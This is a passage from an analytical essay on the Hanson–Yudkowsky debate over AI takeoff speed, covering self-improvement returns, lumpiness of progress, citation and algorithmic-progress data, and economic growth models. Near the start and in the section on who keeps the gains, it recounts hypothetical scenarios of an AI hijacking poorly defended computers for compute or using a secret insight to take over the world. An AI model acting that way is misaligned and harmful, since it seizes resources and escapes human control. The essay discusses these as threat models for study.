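Yudkowsky would probably object to holding *a* fixed. He expected sudden jumps and bottlenecks, so he didn't believe equations could describe how a real AI would improve itself. In one of his scenarios, an AI running on a thousand processors has practically stalled, because it needs fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents others, and gets ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, fifty years become five. Every later improvement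 to its code also runs on far more hardware, which makes it more likely to lead to others. Yudkowsky argued that growth would look smooth only if returns diminished in just the right places to cancel out the jumps.

Uneven returns make a smooth curve less likely, but they don't much favour an explosion, because a burst of progress can end as easily as it starts when the next improvements are harder to find. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky said he thought it impossible for a crude AI to improve itself to the level of a very smart human and then stop. He also thought programmers could not push an AI smoothly past that level without it coming to understand its own workings and taking off. He allowed that they might push one smoothly as far as average human ability, but thought this unlikely and said it would count somewhat against him. He also conceded that growth might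 look exponential over short enough periods, because even a single mind would shift its effort to wherever the returns were best.

These claims are about what the returns are, which the equation doesn't determine. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a later blog post, argues that each improvement will probably take more effort as the AI becomes more capable, so the loop might die out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* asks whether better software could sustain an accelerating loop without more hardware. The answer depends on measured returns to research.

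### Ruling out a curve that nobody can draw

Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* questioned Yudkowsky's confidence that a takeoff wouldn't be slow. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could calculate a takeoff's path, so the reader asked how he could say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months.

Yudkowsky answered that these were different problems. Astronomers can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth, even if they can't say exactly where it will go. Speeds that seem moderate to humans are a small part of all possible speeds, so he expected an AI to improve either slower or faster than that.

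This would be a good answer if an AI's speed were equally likely to fall anywhere in that huge range. But the reader replied that an AI starts at the human pace, because people do all the early work on it, possibly for many years, and that it would rely on them to build parts even later. An AI that starts at human speed and accelerates has to pass through the human range, and the question is how long that takes.

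*Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 blog post, tried to calculate how fast a self-improving AI would improve. Suppose that in 2080 someone builds an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined, and that its software contains 80 years of their work. The AI adds another year's worth of work each year. This improves the software by 1/80, or 1.25 percent, so it takes more than half a century to become twice as good.

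Most of this slowness comes from assuming that the quality of software is proportional to the years of research behind it. If researchers had instead been doubling its quality every two years, the same reasoning would give a two-year doubling time. The post also says that an AI which quickly monopolised industries or hacked many computers could use the extra computing power to make itself superintelligent, much as in Yudkowsky's scenario. Still, it makes sense to start from how fast people are improving AI just before the AI takes over that work.

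### Mediocre before great

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made this idea more general. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first. By this reasoning, there will be an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is one that is great at it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor as the leading gradualist. By a "slow" takeoff, however, Christiano meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, which would still be fast by historical standards.

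Yudkowsky responded in September 2021 with a written commentary and then a live chat, published together as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come first, but thought it might come only a month earlier, or even an hour. He pointed out that a reactor's output is hugely different at a k of 0.999 than at a k of 1.001. The Chicago team did have an almost critical pile before it had a critical one, "one hour earlier". He thought Christiano was assuming that small changes in a design lead to small changes in what it can do.

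Christiano replied that an AI would overtake human researchers when it was improving AI about as fast as they were. He asked why this should happen only once the AI could double its ability in ten seconds, when it could already happen with a doubling time of one year. He expected AI to double the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps double it again after another six months, and again three months after that.

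If the first doubling takes a year, this series adds up to two years, and it has the same shape as the chip engineers' series. So Christiano also expected something like a = 2. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on a model of gradual takeoff, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Christiano disputed that the AI would already be extremely fast when its own contribution to the research first overtook the human one.

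Suppose that human researchers alone would double an AI's ability every year, and that the AI's own contribution follows the growth equation with a = 2. The AI's contribution then takes about two and a half years to grow from a tenth of the human contribution to an equal share. One year later, the AI's ability becomes infinite in the model. People would therefore see the AI become a useful contributor, and then an equal one, before the explosion.

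Yudkowsky's reactor arithmetic supports the same conclusion. At a k of 0.999, each improvement people made would already lead to a thousand in total. If k rose gradually, people would notice the acceleration long before k reached one. For a takeoff to surprise them, k would have to jump, or rise too quickly for anyone to react.

Yudkowsky did expect jumps. He argued that an AI with 95 percent of the necessary techniques might have far less than 10 percent of the effect, just as chimpanzees have most of what human brains have but can't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. On this view, an AI could contribute very little to AI research until the last important piece was in place. He also doubted that anyone could say when an AI was "roughly as fast" as the humans, because he didn't know what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the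 computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but wasn't convinced that it was relevant to anything important.

A jump could also come from a change in people's willingness to use AI. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers, such as journal editors, held up the research, Christiano said he had already included realistic bottlenecks in his figures. But he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. By then the AI could be far better at the work than the people it replaced.

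## Does progress come in a few large insights or many small ones?

Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in jumps partly because he thought a few discoveries about how minds work could matter more than everything else researchers do. Hanson expected AI to advance as most technology has, through very many small improvements. They disagreed about lumpiness, which is how much of total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

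Lumpiness affects how far ahead one project can get. Suppose AI software must become a thousand times more efficient. If this takes about 700 improvements of 1 percent each, a team that lacks the latest ten is about 10 percent behind. If it takes three tenfold improvements, a team that lacks the latest one is behind by a factor of ten. Either way, the gap closes once the team learns what the leader knows, so a large insight gives a lasting advantage only if it stays private. A self-improving AI might also get far ahead through many small private gains, but a large enough insight could have the same effect without any feedback from self-improvement.

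Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson supposed that human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is half a percent, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on many discoveries, it will take about two centuries, give or take perhaps 10 percent. That margin would fit about a hundred discoveries made one after another, because when each takes a random time of the same average length, the typical error as a fraction of the total is one divided by the square root of their number.

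### Ordinary innovation, and why intelligence might differ

Hanson relied on research about innovation in general, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, with an occasional big one. One of his examples was the performance of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. The rise wasn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps made up only a small part of it. He added that big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work, which spreads out their effects.

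Hanson saw the same pattern in tools. Most of what a worker, company or nation usefully knows is specific to certain tasks, and general tools account for only a little of the total value. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will add little to the total, because most tools are a small part of it. He thought that brains, too, are smart mainly because they contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general.

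When Yudkowsky first cited Go programs as evidence for his view, Hanson answered by comparing firms with nations. A small, secretive team can sometimes transform a single product. A nation combines the work of so many teams that one innovation rarely changes its total output much, and it would hurt itself badly by refusing to share ideas with other nations. An AI that could do almost all the mental work in an economy would need abilities about as broad as a nation's, so Hanson expected that a great many teams would build it and share a lot with each other.

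Yudkowsky thought intelligence could be an exception, because a few insights into general thinking might improve an AI's performance at everything. Hanson agreed that the pieces would be large if intelligence were simple, but he said that something made of 100,000 pieces isn't simple, though something made of ten might be. He suspected that people find the simple version plausible because they think of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have had about five deep advantages over everyone else rather than thousands of small ones. Hanson thought there was much better evidence from competition between organisms, firms and nations, where the winners usually have many small advantages.

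One reader of the two men's later exchange pointed out that evolution never selected people for chemistry or computer science, and that these abilities appeared together as by-products of others. An AI might therefore acquire them all at once, with few useful products along the way. Another compared the mind to a toolbox, which contains no wardrobe-building tool but still lets its owner build a wardrobe. General ability could likewise come from many specialised parts, each useful for many tasks. The breadth of human ability fits both accounts, so we can't infer from it how many parts there are.

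Small discoveries can also have a large combined effect. Another of Hanson's readers gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which required many improvements that each added nothing to the yield. Once they were all in place, the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson had already listed nuclear weapons among the rare big innovations, but the example supports Yudkowsky's point that ability can jump when the last necessary piece is added. Such a jump doesn't guarantee a long lead, though, because rivals who had most of the same pieces would still be close behind.

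### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had studied games by human experts and used separate neural networks to suggest moves and to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and studied no human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself and became the strongest version up to that point.

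Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero's success favoured his side. As he remembered it, Hanson had doubted that an AI's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. Yet AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. A single laboratory built it, with a simpler design than its predecessors. In two years, without any recursive self-improvement, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

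Hanson replied that architecture can matter a lot for a simple tool that does a specific task. Computer scientists had found many simple, general methods that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another. But programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is usually harder than finding the right few tools. The team that found the last missing tool could foom only if a few fairly obvious combinations of tools were then enough for almost every task in the economy. Hanson doubted this, but he agreed that neither view was easy to disprove.

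Hanson also thought that one impressive result shouldn't change anyone's estimate much, just as we learn little about how often big earthquakes happen from seeing one, though we would learn more from seeing two in a row. In the 2019 interview, he called AlphaGo a lump that didn't fit perfectly smooth progress, but said it was no lumpier than other advances in the previous seventy years of computing.

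Yudkowsky complained that if Hanson expected things to change only once AI became general, nothing short of the world ending could change his mind. But Hanson said that the complexity of the most capable, broadest systems would be informative even before they reached the human level. He also told AI Impacts that he would be influenced by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, or by evidence of important design differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

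Go is an unusually easy game to learn from practice. A program can simulate it perfectly, see the whole board and know for certain who won, so it can generate as many practice games as it needs. Yudkowsky expected this objection and answered that people had still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. That is a good reply to the idea that accumulated knowledge will protect human experts in every field, but it is less convincing for chemistry or business, where an AI has to get much of its evidence from slow experiments and from people.

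### The citation test

In 2018 Hanson suggested using citations to check whether AI research was unusually lumpy. Researchers cite important papers more often, so if a field advances through a few huge discoveries, its citations should be concentrated in a few papers. He predicted that recent machine learning would not be much lumpier than most research fields had been throughout history.

His prediction drew on evidence that fields hardly differ in how unevenly citations are spread among articles. In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) compared articles from 14 fields. The average article from 1999 had 39 citations in developmental biology but only 6 in aerospace engineering. When they divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, the results fell on almost the same curve. The curve is roughly lognormal, meaning the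 logarithms of the citation counts follow a bell curve, here with a variance of 1.3. With this variance, the top 1 percent of articles get about 12 percent of all citations. Cybernetics, the only computing field in the comparison, had 704 articles and the same variance.

The pattern is less universal than those 14 fields suggested. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184 fields, including the social sciences. They found how many citations, relative to the field's average, put an article in the top 10 percent overall, then calculated the share of each field's articles that passed that mark. The share ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in research on paper and wood. It was below 9 or above 11 percent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. When they excluded uncited articles, as Radicchi and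 colleagues had, 23 of 176 fields were outside this range, compared with an expected 14.

Neither comparison covers modern machine learning. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unequally citations were distributed using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper gets nearly all of them. The coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

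The curve that Radicchi and colleagues found has a Gini coefficient of about 0.58, so computer science seems to have started out as an ordinary field and become more unequal. If citations in computer science also follow a lognormal curve, the rise in its Gini coefficient from 0.60 to 0.69 means that the top 1 percent of papers went from receiving about 13 percent of citations to about 19 percent. That is a noticeable change in the direction Hanson didn't expect, but the other papers still receive more than four-fifths of the citations. The comparison is rough, because the two groups counted citations differently and Lu and colleagues studied all of computer science, not machine learning alone.

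Evidence from other sciences is similar. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compares papers that use AI with other papers in the same fields and finds that citations are spread more unequally among the AI papers in every field examined. The top 20 percent of AI papers get about 80 percent of the citations, compared with about 62 percent under the 2008 curve.

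These figures may not measure the size of discoveries. Lu and colleagues found that the topics researchers wrote about also became more concentrated after 2017, and that 54 percent of the moves between subfields were into AI. Researchers working on the same topic will cite the same papers, whether or not those papers contain unusually big ideas. Citations could also miss real differences in lumpiness. Hanson admitted that if papers are cited according to their rank within a field, the distribution of citations will look the same in every field, however large the best discoveries are. Some of his readers added that companies keep their most valuable results secret. Hanson replied that those who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results.

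### Where the gains in AI software came from

A more direct approach is to measure how much each discovery improved AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Such steady progress suggests many small improvements, but a few large ones could also produce it.

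Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by training small language models with and without particular innovations. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing counts as a tenfold gain. Most of the changes they tested, such as better optimisers and ways of encoding word order, gave gains of less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

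Yet Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of various sizes and compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with computing, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they compared. They extrapolated this trend to the much larger models of 2023 and combined the result with estimates for other innovations.

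| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other innovations in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and the difference may come partly from better data or from many small innovations that Gundlach and colleagues didn't include. But even if the whole difference came from small innovations, the transformer would account for about 59 percent of the larger total.

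This result supports Yudkowsky's view that a single idea can matter more than all the others. By the same extrapolation, the transformer gave a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017. The computing used for notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year, so if the transformer had stayed secret and nobody else had found it, a rival using LSTMs would have needed about three years of growth to catch up.

Other parts of the result fit Hanson's view better. The transformer was only moderately useful in small models, and its advantage grew over several years as companies spent more on computing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can therefore look steady even when nobody invents anything. A series of ever-larger transformers of the same design becomes 63 percent more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve when measured against other transformers. A large insight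 whose value depends on buying more computers is less likely to cause a sudden jump, and because its advantage is small at first, its discoverers may not realise how important it is.

The extrapolation is also a weak point. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* notes that Gundlach and colleagues used small experiments to draw conclusions about models trained with around 100,000 times as much computing. If the transformer's advantage stops growing somewhere in between, its share of the total would be much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't compare different training datasets and considered only innovations up to 2023.

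In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on the different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The gains were mostly independent, so better data usually helped whichever recipe they used.

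The two experiments are compatible, because the oldest recipe that Patel and Han used, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Patel and Han therefore measured progress after that big design change, when the remaining changes to the model were fairly small. The data improved mainly because people collected far more of the web and got better at extracting and filtering it. This is closer to the accumulation of details Hanson had in mind than to a deep insight about intelligence.

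Patel and Han warned against concluding that the model changes were unimportant. Many of them kept training from breaking down as models grew, which made it possible to use far more computing power. This illustrates Hanson's point that a big idea needs many small ones to make it work. The transformer could become hundreds of times more efficient than an LSTM only because other people worked out how to train it at a huge scale. Patel and Han also used small models, which probably benefit more from carefully chosen data than large ones do.

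Nobody has a complete explanation of recent progress. Epoch AI guesses that the computing power needed to reach a given ability now falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a million-fold gain in efficiency, although the two models' designs aren't very different. Epoch AI thinks better data and the growing advantage of a few designs both contributed, but isn't sure they explain the whole gain.

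Language models may also have made a jump of the kind the nuclear bomb illustrates. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes, so it learns nothing if it never succeeds. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that this method began to work for language models partly because better data had made them good enough to succeed some of the time. If so, many small improvements led to a large one by making an existing method useful.

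### Who keeps the gains?

In 2008, Hanson asked why other AIs wouldn't soon adopt whatever one AI discovered. Rivals did adopt the transformer after Google published it, and they built their businesses on it. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the others, if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He answered that ideas cross borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Human ancestors, by contrast, kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because none of their useful genes spread to chimpanzees.

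He then described two extreme cases. In an extremely local takeoff, the few leading projects keep their research secret, and their AIs are so different that an improvement to one is useless to another. One AI begins to improve itself thanks to an algorithm nobody else has. Progress becomes so fast near the end that even a seven-day lead over its nearest rival is enough for this AI to stop all competitors. In an extremely global takeoff, many similar AIs buy and sell improvements. Each AI earns more by selling a discovery to the others than by using it alone, just as a novelist earns more by selling copies of a book than by keeping it private. AIs that fall behind can catch up cheaply, and no single AI can foom on its own.

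Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected very large returns on cognitive reinvestment. In a deliberately extreme example, he imagined a trick that gives an AI superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds of finding it. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the AI has no reason to sell it, since it could take over the world instead. Yudkowsky was also impressed by how incompatible different AI systems were in 2013, but he respected Hanson's argument that successful methods would become more alike, and he noted that sharing code had sped up progress in chess programs. This made him take the global case more seriously.

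Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* models the choice between selling an improvement and keeping it. Hoffman supposes that an AI can buy hardware, H, but has to write its own software, S. Its intelligence rises with S^α × H^β, where α and β measure how much software and hardware matter. The AI does best if it spends a share α/(α + β) of its effort on its own software and the rest on earning money for hardware. If the two matter equally, it splits its effort evenly, even if hardware becomes cheaper. So trade alone doesn't stop an AI from improving itself privately. But if projects sell or share their software, a newcomer can buy everything it needs to build an equally good AI, and Hoffman thinks a single winner is then unlikely.

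### The leaders' lead in 2026

By 2026 the best models were still proprietary, but others were only months behind. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open-weight models on one index and found when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched each score. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

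Other measures give a similar or somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need for them. The task length that proprietary models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so their lead lets them do tasks about 1.7 times as long. The lag is longer in computer security, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched what the leading models could do at least six months earlier.

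These scores can make a follower look better than it is. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, copied one of the largest recent advances, the ability to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this advance was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, and Raschka finds that R1 was only 130 days behind the first proprietary model with the same score. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, released in 2026, can do many of the coding and other tasks that people pay the leading companies for.

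The record so far supports Hanson on how quickly advances spread. But today's short leads don't rule out a local takeoff, because a lead of the same number of days matters more when the leader is improving faster. If the length of tasks an AI can do doubles every 5.5 months, a leader seven days ahead can do tasks about 3 percent longer than its rivals can. If it doubled every day, the leader could do tasks 128 times as long, and rivals would have to copy improvements much faster than they do now to stay close.

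One quick way to copy them is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of BERT, an earlier language model, but took only 3 percent as much computing to train. Distillation makes following much cheaper than leading because someone else has already paid to train the stronger model. A company that sells access to its best model also gives its rivals material to train on. The measured lags don't show how much of the catching up is due to distillation rather than published research or independent work.

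A company can cut off this source by keeping its best model for its own use. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lead could be longer than the measured one. The lead would be hardest to measure in the situation Yudkowsky worried about, where a project doesn't sell its best AI but uses it to build the next one.

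## What does the history of economic growth suggest?

A short lead is worth more when everything is growing faster, so it matters how fast growth could become. Hanson argued that the world economy had already made a few abrupt jumps to faster growth, and that their sizes give some indication of how large the next one might be.

### Three growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) modelled world output over two million years using 54 estimates. Most came from the economist Brad DeLong, who inferred past output from population. Until recently nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so total output roughly followed population. Hanson replaced the figures for the earliest periods with newer estimates based on genetic evidence.

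He then fitted a curve made of three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. The formula allowed each change of mode to be sudden or gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

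The first speed-up compares foragers with animals, whose largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson admitted that the two aren't directly comparable, because brain size isn't output. The last row looks odd because the switch to industry was very gradual. When Hanson revised the paper in 2000, the economy was doubling about every 15 years, and by his formula it was still less than halfway to its new pace.

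Hanson thought a new growth mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. Most such parts slow down as the size of the rest of the economy limits them, but very rarely one transforms the whole economy, which then grows as fast as that part did. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double.

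If the next speed-up matches one of the three in the table, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years output grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. He was less sure about the date. One way of extrapolating put the switch in 1976 or 1996, both already past, and others put it between 2067 and 2120.

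The forecast of a few weeks depends heavily on the choice of formula. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. This splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. When he first announced the idea, in a June 1998 message called *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his range was one month to four years. In the abstract of the final version of the paper, he writes that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

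In a later essay, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2*, Hanson expected the economy's doubling time to shrink by a factor of 60 to 250, from the current 15 years to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time in the table, a pace the world economy has never reached.

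### How ems could speed up growth

The growth record doesn't reveal what would cause another jump. Hanson's favourite candidate was the em, because it would turn capital into skilled labour.

Investing in more machines normally brings diminishing returns because there aren't enough extra workers to use them. In a standard formula where 30 percent of all income goes to the owners of machines, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only 23 percent. With ems, doubling the equipment also doubles the workforce, so output doubles too, as long as land and raw materials don't run short. The economy can reinvest its output this way repeatedly without waiting for people to grow up and learn a trade.

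In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that most inventions can't do this because when one input becomes cheap, the others become bottlenecks. Even free electricity generation would make little difference at first, because most of the price of electricity is for delivery. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but people who understood both computers and the businesses using them still took years to train. Ems would remove that bottleneck, since a company could train one and copy it.

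This explains why growth could speed up, but not why the economy should double in weeks. To double every month, the economy would have to produce goods worth its entire stock of equipment about every six weeks and reinvest all of them. Hanson's models of machine intelligence gave various speeds. A reader of Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* quotes one case in which annual growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent, a doubling time of 18 months. The growth-modes paper mentions "a year or so, or even much less". The forecast of a few weeks therefore rests mainly on the historical pattern. The reasoning about labour also applies to any other software that can do skilled work, which matters because other AI arrived before ems.

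### Curves or causes?

Hanson called his method an outside view, meaning a forecast based on similar past cases instead of the details of the case at hand. Psychologists have found that people predict when they'll finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling last year than by imagining this year's trips. Hanson expected people to argue that the next jump in growth would be an exception, as they had done for the dotcom economy.

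Hanson also objected to the concepts Yudkowsky used, such as recursion and optimisation. In a December 2008 post, "Test Near, Apply Far", he argued that anyone can invent abstractions, and that people should first check whether those abstractions give useful insights into familiar things. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. In a later post, "Vet Abstractions", he still called this his main criticism of discussions about AI risk.

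Yudkowsky replied in the 2013 report with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. While the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, economists noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship broke down. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to model the causes behind a curve, its microfoundations, if those causes might change.

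Yudkowsky gave the example of a chart that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had, on which Moore's law continued at the same pace even after $1,000 could buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil whether that made sense. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligence would keep the law going. He seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds improving them got better.

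Yudkowsky thought this treated the curve as more basic than the engineers who produce it. He expected faster minds to need less than 18 months for each doubling, as in his thought experiment about engineers who run on their own chips.

The critique applies less to Hanson, as Yudkowsky partly recognised when he said it would be unfair to treat the conversation with Kurzweil as a model of their debate. Hanson expected the growth rate to jump rather than continue at its current level, and he used earlier jumps to estimate the size of the next one. But the critique still applies to that estimate. People took up farming and industry with much the same brains, so those two jumps are a poor guide to one in which the minds themselves improve.

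Hanson's em economy also left out smarter minds, which Yudkowsky thought mattered a great deal. He expected that using extra computing power to run faster, larger or better-designed minds would be more valuable than using it to run more minds. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that leaving factors out of a formal model doesn't mean he considered them negligible, and that modellers can hardly avoid leaving out important ones. Yudkowsky agreed but said that the omission predictably made the estimate too low. That isn't certain, because a simple model can also leave out obstacles, such as scarce materials, that would slow growth.

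Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes an outside view chooses a different set of past cases, or reference class. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone online chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky argued that the outside view works for Christmas shopping because this year's is so much like last year's, and that it should work less well for something that differs from all the past cases more than they differ from one another. He did not know how to settle a dispute between reference classes, whereas people who disagree about causes can at least look for evidence of them.

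Yudkowsky conceded that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data, and that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions. Hanson's demand for testing was therefore reasonable, but his method also needs testing, and the growth record is the obvious place to start.

### One accelerating curve

A different outside view does without separate modes. David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, supposed that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the basic equation is

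growth rate = s·y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant and B determines how strongly size affects growth. This is the equation dI/dt = c·I^a from the discussion of self-improving AI, with a equal to 1 + B, so output becomes infinite at some finite date if B is above zero.

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population. They predicted, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

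There is a good theoretical reason to expect acceleration, though. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, explains it with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people double the first three, output doubles. If they also double technology, everyone gets twice as much from the same inputs, so output quadruples. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which raises all four from two units to six, and output grows ninefold, to 36. Technology has this effect because any number of people can use the same idea at once.

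Many standard growth models avoid such an explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman found that once technology and every other input depend on investment, steady growth is almost impossible. Under plausible assumptions the economy explodes, even if each new idea is somewhat harder to find than the last.

Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues, to the model and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman didn't believe this would happen, because inventions take time to spread and resources can run out. He took the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

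Roodman also tested how well the model predicted each period from the data before it. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Three such results in a row suggest that the industrial revolution was a break rather than luck, which supports Hanson. But since 1990 growth has been slower than the model predicts.

*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on DeLong's figures, shows the same slowdown. World output doubled over the 1,000 years to AD 1000. The next doublings took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of them ending in 1975. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the one following it was taking even longer.

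Hanson's preferred formula didn't predict this either. It implies that the economy should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but by Roodman's figures doubling took 19 years. The two men used different data, which explains part of the gap. DeLong (1998) multiplied modern output by four to account for goods that didn't exist in 1800, a factor he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Adding the average annual growth implied by that factor would shorten the doubling time from 19 years to about 16, still longer than the 13 implied by Hanson's formula.

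One explanation for the slowdown is that people stopped turning extra output into larger families. *Phase transitions and AGI* argues that if AI can replace human labour, economic growth could accelerate again as it once did, because AI workers could make up for slower population growth. Hanson's argument about ems is much the same. The two outside views describe history differently, but both give a reason to expect faster growth once investment can buy workers.

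### Can the ancient data tell them apart?

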